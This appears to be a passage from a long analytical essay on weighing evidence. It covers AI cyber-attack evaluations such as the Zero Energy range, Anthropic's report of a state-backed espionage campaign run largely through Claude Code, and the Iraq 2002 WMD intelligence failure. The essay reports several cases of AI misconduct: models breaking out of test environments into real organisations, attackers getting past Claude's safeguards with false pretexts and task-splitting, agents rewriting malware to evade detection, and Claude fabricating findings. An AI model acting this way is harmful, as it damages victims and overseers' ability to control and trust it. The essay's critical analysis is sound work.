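The small models fell further behind on exploits. The FreeBSD flaw gives an attacker about 304 bytes to work with, and the attack that Mythos built needed more than 1,000, so Mythos split it across 15 requests. When Fort described this constraint to the small models, none proposed splitting the attack that way. Several proposed other solutions, but he did not run them. His results therefore agree with Epoch AI's review, which found the gap clearest in building exploits.

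AISLE later offered better evidence about searching when it ran its own system on FreeBSD, after Anthropic had finished searching it, and found three more vulnerabilities. Mythos had therefore not found everything, and another system could usefully search a whole operating system. But the flaws Mythos found had been fixed by then, so the result doesn't show that AISLE would have found them. A fair comparison would give both systems the same unrepaired code and budget, then count the real flaws and false alarms.

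### December 2026: the Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute had said in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved the range.

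| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Weak | Automated security controls, but nobody watching |
| Route to the goal | Planted by the testers | None planted |
| Starting access | A place on the network | More internal access than the testers intended, but no login details |
| First models to solve it | Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6 Astra, in 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra, in 12 of 12 |

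This is a far better capability claim than Warner's because the institute stated the main conditions along with the result, and each condition changes what a reader can infer.

The most important feature of the test is that nobody planted a route for the models to find. In an ordinary range, a model can succeed by finding the weakness that the designers left for it. The abstract of the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives the aim as testing whether models could "discover and exploit an attack path" that nobody had put there. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the network was not trivially weak. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute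 thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Because every completed run succeeded, an attacker would rarely need a second try. A model with a 78% success rate would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so twelve straight successes don't prove perfect reliability. The completed runs exclude one by GPT-6 Astra that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. Even if that run counted as a failure, the score would be 11 out of 12.

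OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the result shows what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get it to do. It applies most directly to anyone who steals the model and to users whom OpenAI approves for a more permissive version. It also applies to anyone who can jailbreak the public version, and the institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is a reason not to dismiss that possibility.

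No security team was monitoring the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours, and an alert team could do a lot in that time. The test didn't measure whether a team would notice anything. Irregular's earlier results suggest that hiding is harder for GPT-6 Astra than breaking in, but many real companies have nobody watching overnight.

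A setup mistake gave the models the extra starting access. They had no passwords, but the institute says they in effect began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that they can move through a well-built network, but weak evidence that they can get into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately. If the mistake affected every model equally, it doesn't undermine the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

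The institute says that its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", partly because they can carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. But an attack that starts with a foothold is not end-to-end, because the attacker already has initial access. Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware also had more mixed results. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

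The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, against $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, an attacker who had the model could attack a hundred such networks for about $17,000, so money would hardly be a limit. But these figures are estimates of the cost of running the model, and a criminal would also have to pay for the foothold, which the testers supplied by accident.

Most headlines used the best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That was almost three times as fast as the median run. Thesis9 also criticises coverage that compared the model's five hours with the institute's five months, because the institute spent those months building the network, not attacking it.

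The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill since, for example, they had no internet access during the test and a real attacker would. But the results are not a floor for the models' success against real companies. Most companies have larger networks, with cloud services and employees, which give an attacker more ways in but also more to search through. Some also have a security team that can cut the attack off.

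### Tests that reached real systems

Some evidence about real networks came from accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a test environment and into outside systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described similar intrusions at three organisations. Anthropic later reported a fourth, which its first search of the records had missed.

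OpenAI's disclosure is easier to check because the affected company was publicly identified as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Willison, 2026), and could contradict OpenAI. Anthropic contacted the organisations in its first three cases but did not name them, according to PBS, so outsiders can't ask them for confirmation. The basic claim is credible in both disclosures because each company was admitting to something embarrassing. In Anthropic's three cases, the models used simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Some real organisations are evidently no better defended than The Last Ones, but these incidents don't show how a model would fare against a network like Zero Energy with people guarding it.

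## November 2025: Anthropic reports a spying campaign run mostly by AI

Eight months before those accidents, Anthropic reported that spies had deliberately used Claude to attack real organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, describes an operation that Anthropic noticed in mid-September. A group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in "a handful" of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, and attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

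This claim started with a better source than Warner's, because Anthropic had records of what the attackers asked Claude to do and its own staff had investigated. But nobody outside the company could read those records.

The attackers had built a program that handed out jobs to many copies of Claude and tracked the results. An operator entered a target, and the program had Claude map the target's network, look for vulnerabilities and write exploits. Claude then tried stolen passwords on other machines, searched databases and sorted the data by its value to a spy. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators pretended to work for security firms doing defensive tests, and the program gave Claude jobs that each looked harmless on their own.

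People had to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter summary published the same day under the same title, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6" such decisions per hacking campaign. Anthropic first wrote in the summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower.

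### What the percentage counted

Anthropic has said that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but it has described that work in at least four ways. In the report, it called the work "tactical", which excludes strategy. In the next paragraph, it put people's share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", which seems to exclude nothing. In the summary, it wrote that Claude performed 80 to 90% "of the campaign". Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work that had "previously required humans to do", according to the transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

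Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not explain how it turned these into a percentage. Its figures would also support other estimates. If you count six human decisions against thousands of requests, the AI's share is over 99%. The report also gives working times. Claude typically spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the review. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter jobs, people accounted for about 3 to 5% of the working time.

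So Anthropic's figure is lower than either of these counts would give, perhaps because the company allowed for human work such as choosing targets. But Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, so it could not directly observe the hours people spent setting up servers or checking stolen passwords by hand. It also found signs that the attackers had passed their access on to other teams, whose work may not appear in Claude's records.

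The pace of the requests shows that nobody typed each one. Anthropic wrote that it "proves" an autonomous model was at work, but ordinary scripts are fast too, and a program written by people managed the move between phases. Better evidence of autonomy is that Claude wrote exploits for the particular flaws it found and picked out the valuable data, which would be hard to do with a fixed script.

### Who supplied the skill

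In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that people had done it. They also had to connect Claude to a set of open-source hacking tools, which takes programming skill and planning. "That's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic," he said.

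It is less clear who divided the attack into innocent-looking tasks, a step that may have taken considerable skill. Anthropic wrote in the full report that the framework used Claude to break attacks into tasks for other copies of Claude, but wrote in the summary that the attackers broke them down. Both could be true if people designed the general scheme and Claude filled in the details.

A small share of an attack's steps can require most of the skill. Suppose an attack has 100 steps, each of which would take a person an hour. An AI does 90 of them, such as scanning machines and sorting files, and repeats any that fail until they work. People do the other 10, which include setting up the framework, choosing the target and telling real flaws from imaginary ones, and the attack fails if any of the 10 goes wrong. Experts who get each of the 10 right 95% of the time succeed in about 60% of their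 attacks (0.95¹⁰). Amateurs who get each one right half the time succeed in about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰), even though the AI still does 90% of the steps.

Without the AI, the experts could do the 90 routine steps themselves and still succeed 60% of the time, but each attack would take them 100 hours instead of 10. The AI lets them carry out ten times as many attacks in the same time, but it doesn't improve their odds of success in each attack.

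Anthropic's other estimate was of this kind. Graham testified that Claude had let the attackers do the work of a ten-person team with one operator in charge, and Klein also gave CyberScoop a figure of about ten. Automating 80% of the effort multiplies what each person can do by five, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten, so the ten-person team matches the top of Anthropic's range. The two figures may be the same estimate expressed in two ways, in which case neither supports the other. Still, a tenfold increase would matter a great deal to a spy agency short of skilled hackers, even if people supplied all the skill.

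### Failed attacks and invented results

Most of the attacks failed. SC Media estimated a success rate of roughly 10 to 17%, based on "a handful" meaning three to five organisations, and noted that the low rate could reflect either good defences or the limits of the AI. Anthropic also banned the attackers' accounts as it found them, which may have cut some attempts short. Nobody has reported how often the same hackers succeed without Claude, so there is no baseline for comparison. Graham testified that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling".

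According to the full report, Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and some of its critical discoveries turned out to be public information, so the operators had to check its results carefully. This makes the percentage harder to interpret, because the records may show the production of a false password as AI work but leave out the time someone wastes trying it.

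If the attackers couldn't trust Claude's reports of success, an investigator couldn't rely on the same records to show that an intrusion had succeeded. Anthropic wrote that it had "validated" the handful of successful intrusions and had notified affected organisations where appropriate. It did not say how it had validated them or whether any victim had confirmed a break-in.

### The missing indicators

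Security investigators usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this one. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes these as traces of a particular campaign, such as the attackers' tools or the computers they attacked from. An organisation that finds the same traces in its own systems can infer that it was a victim too.

Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who rated it "90% Flex 10% Value".

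Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to give them to the general public. There are good reasons to withhold them. Attackers can learn from a public list which of their servers investigators have found, and the list may help others work out who the victims were. When the attackers use common tools, listing those tools also causes many false alarms about legitimate security testers. The first reason was weaker than usual here, because Anthropic had banned the accounts weeks before it published, so the attackers already knew they had been caught. Withholding the indicators also left organisations without access to them no way to check whether they had been targets.

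Indicators would have settled only some of the doubts. A matching address in a victim's records would help confirm the intrusion, but it would not show whether a person or Claude had chosen the commands. Checking the 80 to 90% figure would require the prompts, the outputs and the failures, which Easterly also asked for. Anthropic could have let an independent reviewer read these in confidence, without publicly revealing how to fool Claude.

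### The case for blaming China

Anthropic stated as fact in its full report that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but in the summary it called this an assessment made with "high confidence". It did not give its reasons in either document. SC Media pointed out that no government intelligence agency had publicly backed the attribution at the time.

Anthropic gave its reasons later, in interviews and testimony. Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers and that the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The hackers worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein added that he could not reveal everything. Graham, under oath, also mentioned lunch breaks and technical evidence from the network the attackers had used to hide their location.

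The working hours are weak evidence because several other countries share China's time zone and a careful impostor could keep Chinese hours. The holiday is somewhat stronger evidence. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger than either because it is harder to fake, but Anthropic has not published it.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. That suggestion fits poorly with their efforts to hide their location and purpose. Graham's simpler explanation was that they used Claude because American models were the best available.

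### What members of Congress made of it

On 26 November, three Republican committee chairmen wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, asking him to testify. Their letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) relayed Anthropic's account fairly faithfully, attributing 80 to 90% of the "tactical workload" to Claude and mentioning the human decisions and the fabricated results. The accompanying press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), described the operation more cautiously than Anthropic had, calling it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the headline. The chairmen treated the attribution to China as established but cited only Anthropic and press coverage, so their letter does not count as government confirmation.

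The claims grew at the hearing on 17 December, where Graham testified for Anthropic.

| Speaker | Words in the transcript | What Anthropic had reported |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Brecheen, Republican | Complex attacks can now run "with little to no human interaction" | People chose the targets and approved the main steps |
| Seth Magaziner, Democrat | "The Chinese government" had launched an AI-powered attack "against our country" | A state-sponsored group had attacked targets in several countries |
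| Andy Ogles, Republican | It was "an intentional attack to undermine the United States of America" | The group was collecting intelligence from companies and governments |
| Michael Coates, witness | The attack hit "multiple targets across the United States" | No list of victims or count of American ones |

Brecheen had signed the letter three weeks earlier, so he had seen the more careful version. But his phrase is close to Anthropic's own summary, which called the campaign a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention". Graham said in his opening remarks that an operator had chosen the targets and that only a handful of attacks had worked, but he mentioned the required approvals and the invented results only in his written statement. No member asked about the invented results.

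The claim that the targets were American has even less support. Graham's written statement describes them as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well have been American, but Anthropic did not publish anything saying that all or most of the targets were. Graham did not correct Magaziner, though he did correct a congressman who seemed to think the hackers had broken into Anthropic itself. The error then spread to the security profession through an article Lee wrote about the hearing for SANS, a training organisation. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* refers to "approximately 30 US targets". Readers can still trace these changes because the hearing has an official transcript and the original report is public.

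Magaziner cited the attack as a reason not to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The attack supports that only indirectly, since the hackers used an American model on American infrastructure. Graham argued for chip controls because, with enough chips, Chinese labs could train models as good at hacking as American ones, and American companies would no longer see the attacks coming. This forecast is plausible, but it comes from a company that competes with those labs. His other main requests, for government testing of models and better channels for sharing warnings, make sense even if the AI did much less than 80% of the work.

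### What 2026 added

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. The company wrote that the operating model it had described in November 2025 had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

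One case involved a Russian-speaking hacker whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic linked the activity to Midnight Blizzard, a known hacking group. It found that the group had planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the software no longer detected it. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

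The evidence in this case is easier to check because Anthropic named the malicious programs and included a section of indicators, which the critics had asked for in 2025. Microsoft had also published a report in July on one of the group's methods, hijacking hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. That report supports Anthropic's account of the method but would not by itself confirm how much of the work AI did.

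The biggest change is in how much skill attackers need. By September 2026, anyone could download frameworks such as PentAGI that reproduce much of what the 2025 attackers had to build. In the invented example, the amateurs would no longer have to do one of the hardest of the ten human steps, which would improve their odds. Anthropic concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and its cases include individual criminals who each attacked many victims. Tests such as Zero Energy also make it more plausible that a model can carry out long stretches of an attack by itself.

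Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are. They also don't establish whether Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in September 2025. The new report has a similar problem, because Anthropic did not say what it counted as work when it wrote that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work" in one case. In that case, criminals collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

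## Iraq 2002: how doubtful evidence became a confident assessment

Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to read the records behind its spying report, but investigators did eventually read the records behind the far more consequential claims that US intelligence agencies made about Iraq's weapons before the invasion of March 2003. In October 2002 the agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of paper, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons and found no biological stocks, no substantial chemical stocks and no sign of work on a nuclear bomb after 1991.

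Three inquiries examined what had gone wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on interviews with more than 200 people. The Butler Review's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) found "serious flaws" in the British intelligence, according to Stinson's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). In March 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, told President Bush that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements, the Arms Control Association reported. The commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, follows the two most important pieces of evidence in detail.

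### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of tubes of a strong aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a rotor at very high speed, so the rotor must be very strong. But the body of Iraq's Nasser 81 artillery rocket was also an aluminium tube. The Energy Department, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were for these rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed.

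| Feature | Why it seemed to suggest centrifuges | What weakened the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | It was strong enough for rotors | Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy in its rockets |
| Wall thickness | Army specialists thought it too thick for a rocket | It was exactly the thickness of the Nasser 81 |
| Precision | It seemed excessive for a rocket | Iraq's earlier centrifuges had needed more, and inexperienced engineers often ask for too much when copying a design |
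| Price | Up to $17.50 per tube seemed high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |

The size of the order also fitted rockets better. Tests at Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory, showed that such narrow tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for at least 100,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking its first bomb had ever run so many machines, but an army can easily use up that many rockets.

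All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this when it told senior officials about the dispute. But this hardly helps to decide whether the tubes were meant for rockets or centrifuges, because a tube bought for a rocket could also work, badly, as a rotor. The tubes' match with the Nasser 81 rocket is much better evidence, because someone buying rocket tubes would naturally order the rocket's exact dimensions, while someone buying rotors would have little reason to.

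The CIA suspected that Iraq was using rockets as a cover story. But the former head of Iraq's enrichment programme told investigators after the war that rockets would have been a poor cover, because Iraq had trouble importing anything at all.

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center reassured the CIA. Its specialists in conventional weapons called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, although the Energy Department had published them within the government in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied the Nasser 81. The agency refused in September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* blames much of the error on "sheer technical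 incompetence", which seems fair.

The evidence that the tubes were for rockets had gaps. The Iraq Survey Group found that shortly before the war, Iraq had accepted lower-quality, Iraqi-made tubes for its rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. The group attributed this to bureaucracy and to engineers' fear of their boss. That explanation is plausible, but American analysts could not have known it in 2002.

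### How the estimate treated the dissent

After senators asked for an estimate, the agencies wrote one in about three weeks and held a single all-day meeting to settle their differences. They reported that "most agencies" saw the tubes as compelling evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Four agencies held that view, but as the Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out, two of them mainly collected intercepts and satellite images. The agencies that analysed evidence from all sources were split evenly, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency against the Energy and State Departments. A reader who saw only the majority view would not have learned that the nuclear experts disagreed.

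The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but weakened its dissent by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited other purchases, the movements of scientists and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The best known of those reports, about Niger, later proved to be based on forged documents. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached the same conclusion without the tubes. If the CIA was right that the case depended on the tubes, and the Energy Department was right that the tubes were for rockets, the case failed. Only the State Department's bureau rejected the conclusion, seeing "at most, a limited" nuclear effort.

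British analysts were more careful at first. Lord Butler's committee approved of how they described the tubes in an early assessment, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, a chapter of the later Chilcot report. But the committee also found that the government's public dossier left out the "substantial re-engineering" the tubes would have needed to work as rotors, according to The Independent. That omission made a nuclear purpose look more likely than the analysts had judged.

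### The man nobody had checked

Earlier American estimates had concluded that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002 the agencies wrote that it "has" them, and they expressed "high confidence" in this, but only "moderate confidence" about the nuclear programme. The new conclusion relied mainly on one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. The step from saying Iraq could have the weapons to saying it has them is as large as the step from finding flaws to breaking in, on which Warner's claim depends.

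In early 2000 Curveball told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories. The WMD Commission did not name the service, but Wikipedia's *Iraq Intelligence Commission* identifies his handlers as German. They passed his statements to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon agency that gathers intelligence from people. That agency sent out almost 100 reports from him in under two years. Its officials regarded themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether he was reliable.

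The analysts never met Curveball before the war. The foreign intelligence service handling him refused to give the Americans regular access, saying that he would not speak to them and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English. One American, a Defense Department employee working at the CIA, did meet him in May 2000. Curveball claimed to have been present at an accident that killed several co-workers, and the employee wanted to find out whether he had been exposed to a germ agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive. Curveball seemed to have a hangover, which proved little, but he also spoke excellent English, which was more worrying because it contradicted what his handlers had said.

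More warnings followed.

| When | Who raised the doubt | What they said | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2001 | The service handling him | He was "out of control" and they could not find him | CIA weapons analysts saw the message, but analysts at other agencies did not |
| 2001 | Two foreign services | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks took | Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool satellites |
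| April 2002 | Another foreign service | Much of his account seemed true, but some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | CIA analysts continued to trust him |
| Autumn 2002 | A representative of the handling service, at lunch with a CIA division chief | He had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator | The division chief passed it on but did not realise how much depended on Curveball |

The analysts trusted him largely because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound. This was weak evidence that he had seen a germ factory, because a chemical engineer who was making one up would also get the technical details right. In the estimate, the agencies called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would think somebody had checked him.

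### How his story reached the United Nations

In December 2002, when officials wanted to use Curveball's information in public, an assistant to the CIA's deputy director called a meeting about him. A manager from the division that dealt with the foreign intelligence service argued that nobody had properly vetted him. She noted that his reports had improved suspiciously over time and that he had become less helpful after getting the equivalent of a green card. A weapons analyst replied that other evidence corroborated him. The manager said it showed only that he had been to a place he described, not that he knew of any germ weapons there. The assistant relied on the analyst, who knew the case best, and played down the doubts in his summary.

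On 27 January 2003 the CIA's office in the country whose intelligence service was handling Curveball warned headquarters that no one had been able to verify his information. By then Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was preparing to present the American case to the UN Security Council.

Accounts differ about what the CIA's leaders knew. The division chief said he cut Curveball's material from a draft of Powell's speech and warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, who answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true". McLaughlin remembered no such meeting and said he would never have allowed the material to be used if anyone had raised reservations. Two colleagues recalled the division chief telling them about the warning at around that time, which supports his account but doesn't independently confirm it. He also said he mentioned the problem to the CIA's director, George Tenet, by phone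 the night before the speech, but Tenet denied this.

The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form, but found that the criticism became milder as it moved up the agency and when people put it in writing. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts. He and his staff had spent days removing doubtful claims from his speech, but the version he gave on 5 February 2003 still relied on Curveball.

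Powell also relied on another bad source, a man introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT had warned in May 2002 that this man was a fabricator but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the warning attended two meetings on Powell's speech but did not realise that the information under discussion came from the same man.

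After the war, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. Travel records showed he had not been in Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. The CIA formally withdrew his reporting in May.

### What the public read

Before the war, the public saw a white paper, not the full estimate. Officials had begun the white paper in May 2002 as a separate project and completed it using a declassified version of the estimate's key judgements. It omitted a caveat about chemical weapons. The agencies had begun the classified passage with "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile", then written that Saddam Hussein probably had at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents and possibly as much as 500. In the white paper, this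 became "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agents."

The word "probably" remained, but readers could no longer see how little the agencies knew. The agencies had based the figure mostly on gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons and on its capacity to make new ones, not on direct evidence of a stockpile.

Elsewhere in the white paper, the editors removed "we judge" from statements about germ weapons, which presented opinions as facts, and added that Iraq could use them against the American homeland. The official in charge told the Senate committee that he had avoided "we" for style, because he did not know whose name the paper would carry. He also thought the title "key judgments" made it clear that these were opinions. He may well be right, but officials had conveyed uncertainty in a 1998 white paper on the same subject with phrases that did not need "we", such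 as "the evidence strongly suggests".

The white paper also replaced the Energy Department's dissent on the tubes with the words "some believe". Officials explained that they did not name disagreeing agencies in public papers because naming them could help Iraq choose a plausible cover story. This precaution was sensible if Iraq was lying about the tubes, but if Iraq was telling the truth, the precaution hid the opinion of the best-qualified experts from the public.

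Some caveats had disappeared even earlier, between the body of the classified estimate and its summary. The summary stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. One CIA analyst told the committee that this statement was less accurate than the body of the estimate, and another would have preferred to begin the statement with "we judge that".

### How weak evidence came to look strong

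Curveball's story counted more than once. The estimate attributed the claim about mobile factories to several sources, but besides Curveball, one was the known fabricator and the other two had supplied one report each. CIA reports often did not show whether several came from the same person, and repetition in the president's daily briefings could look like confirmation. Allied services shared intelligence without revealing their sources, so they could unknowingly confirm each other's information.

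Curveball also influenced the judgement on chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. This inference was reasonable, but it meant that two apparently separate findings depended partly on the same source.

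Analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and their determination not to do so again also shaped their assumptions. They built new judgements on older ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. For example, they took a certain kind of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons. They inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and from those movements that it had recently made more. If each of these three steps had a 70% chance of being right given the one before, the chain would have only a 34% chance (0.7³). A reader who saw only the last step might think the chance was 70%.

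Analysts often attributed missing evidence to Iraqi deception. After UN inspectors (UNSCOM) had failed to find the mobile factories, the CIA told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". But a failed search cannot make it more likely that the factories exist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think there is an 80% chance they exist, and that each search would have a 30% chance of finding them if they did. One failed search should lower your estimate to about 74%, and five independent ones to about 40%. If Iraq could hide the factories perfectly, failed searches should leave your estimate at 80%.

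### Was the main conclusion reasonable?

The political scientist Robert Jervis is associated with the more forgiving view that the agencies' main conclusion was reasonable on the evidence, but that they held it with too much confidence. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the past, lied about its programmes and obstructed inspectors. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons and stop work. Outsiders struggled to see why he would give up his weapons and still behave as if he were hiding them. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted to end sanctions while still looking strong to his enemies.

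The WMD Commission came close to this view. It called the analysts' starting hypothesis "not unreasonable" but complained that the hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption". It also doubted that more attention to Iraqi politics would have changed the analysts' conclusion, because regional specialists shared their assumptions. Other countries' agencies also believed Iraq had such weapons, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the agencies had shared so much intelligence.

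The argument is convincing for chemical and biological weapons, at least as a suspicion, but less so for the nuclear programme. The agencies could have answered the technical question about the tubes with facts they already had or could easily have obtained, and the State Department's analysts came much closer to the truth with the same evidence.

An estimate that described Iraq's weapons as a strong suspicion would also have given governments a better reason to let UN inspectors finish their work, though leaders who wanted a war might have gone ahead anyway. The inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and the IAEA found that the tubes fitted Iraq's explanation. The CIA suggested in response that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. In March 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's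 *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

### Political pressure

Neither American inquiry found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Analysts told the commission that they had believed what they wrote. According to Acronym Institute's summary, the Butler inquiry found no deliberate distortion by politicians, though the government had pushed the intelligence to its "outer limits".

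The timing supports the analysts on one point. They raised their estimate of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, before Bush took office, and the CIA adopted its view of the tubes before the attacks of September 2001. Their work on terrorism is another reason to believe them. Senior Pentagon officials wanted a stronger case for links between Iraq and al-Qaida, and a CIA manager asked her staff to stretch the evidence as far as it would go, but the resulting paper found no conclusive evidence that the two had cooperated on specific attacks. The CIA also told readers at the start of the paper that its approach was "purposefully aggressive". The estimate on weapons had no such warning, although analysts had leaned towards the worst case there too.

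But there was indirect pressure. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". Another official described a "zeitgeist" in which war seemed inevitable, and some analysts expected dissent to be unwelcome. People in that position can sincerely believe a conclusion and still check it less carefully than they would have checked the opposite one.

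The inquiries also had limited mandates. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The Senate committee left officials' public statements for a later report, and the White House refused to let it see the president's daily briefings. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argued that without knowing how hard the White House had pushed, nobody could tell whether the commission had proposed the right remedies. Carnegie's earlier *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. That is a fair summary of the evidence about the analysts. How politicians used the analysts' work is a separate question, and the Arms Control Association notes that administration officials played down the dissents on the tubes.

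### What changed afterwards

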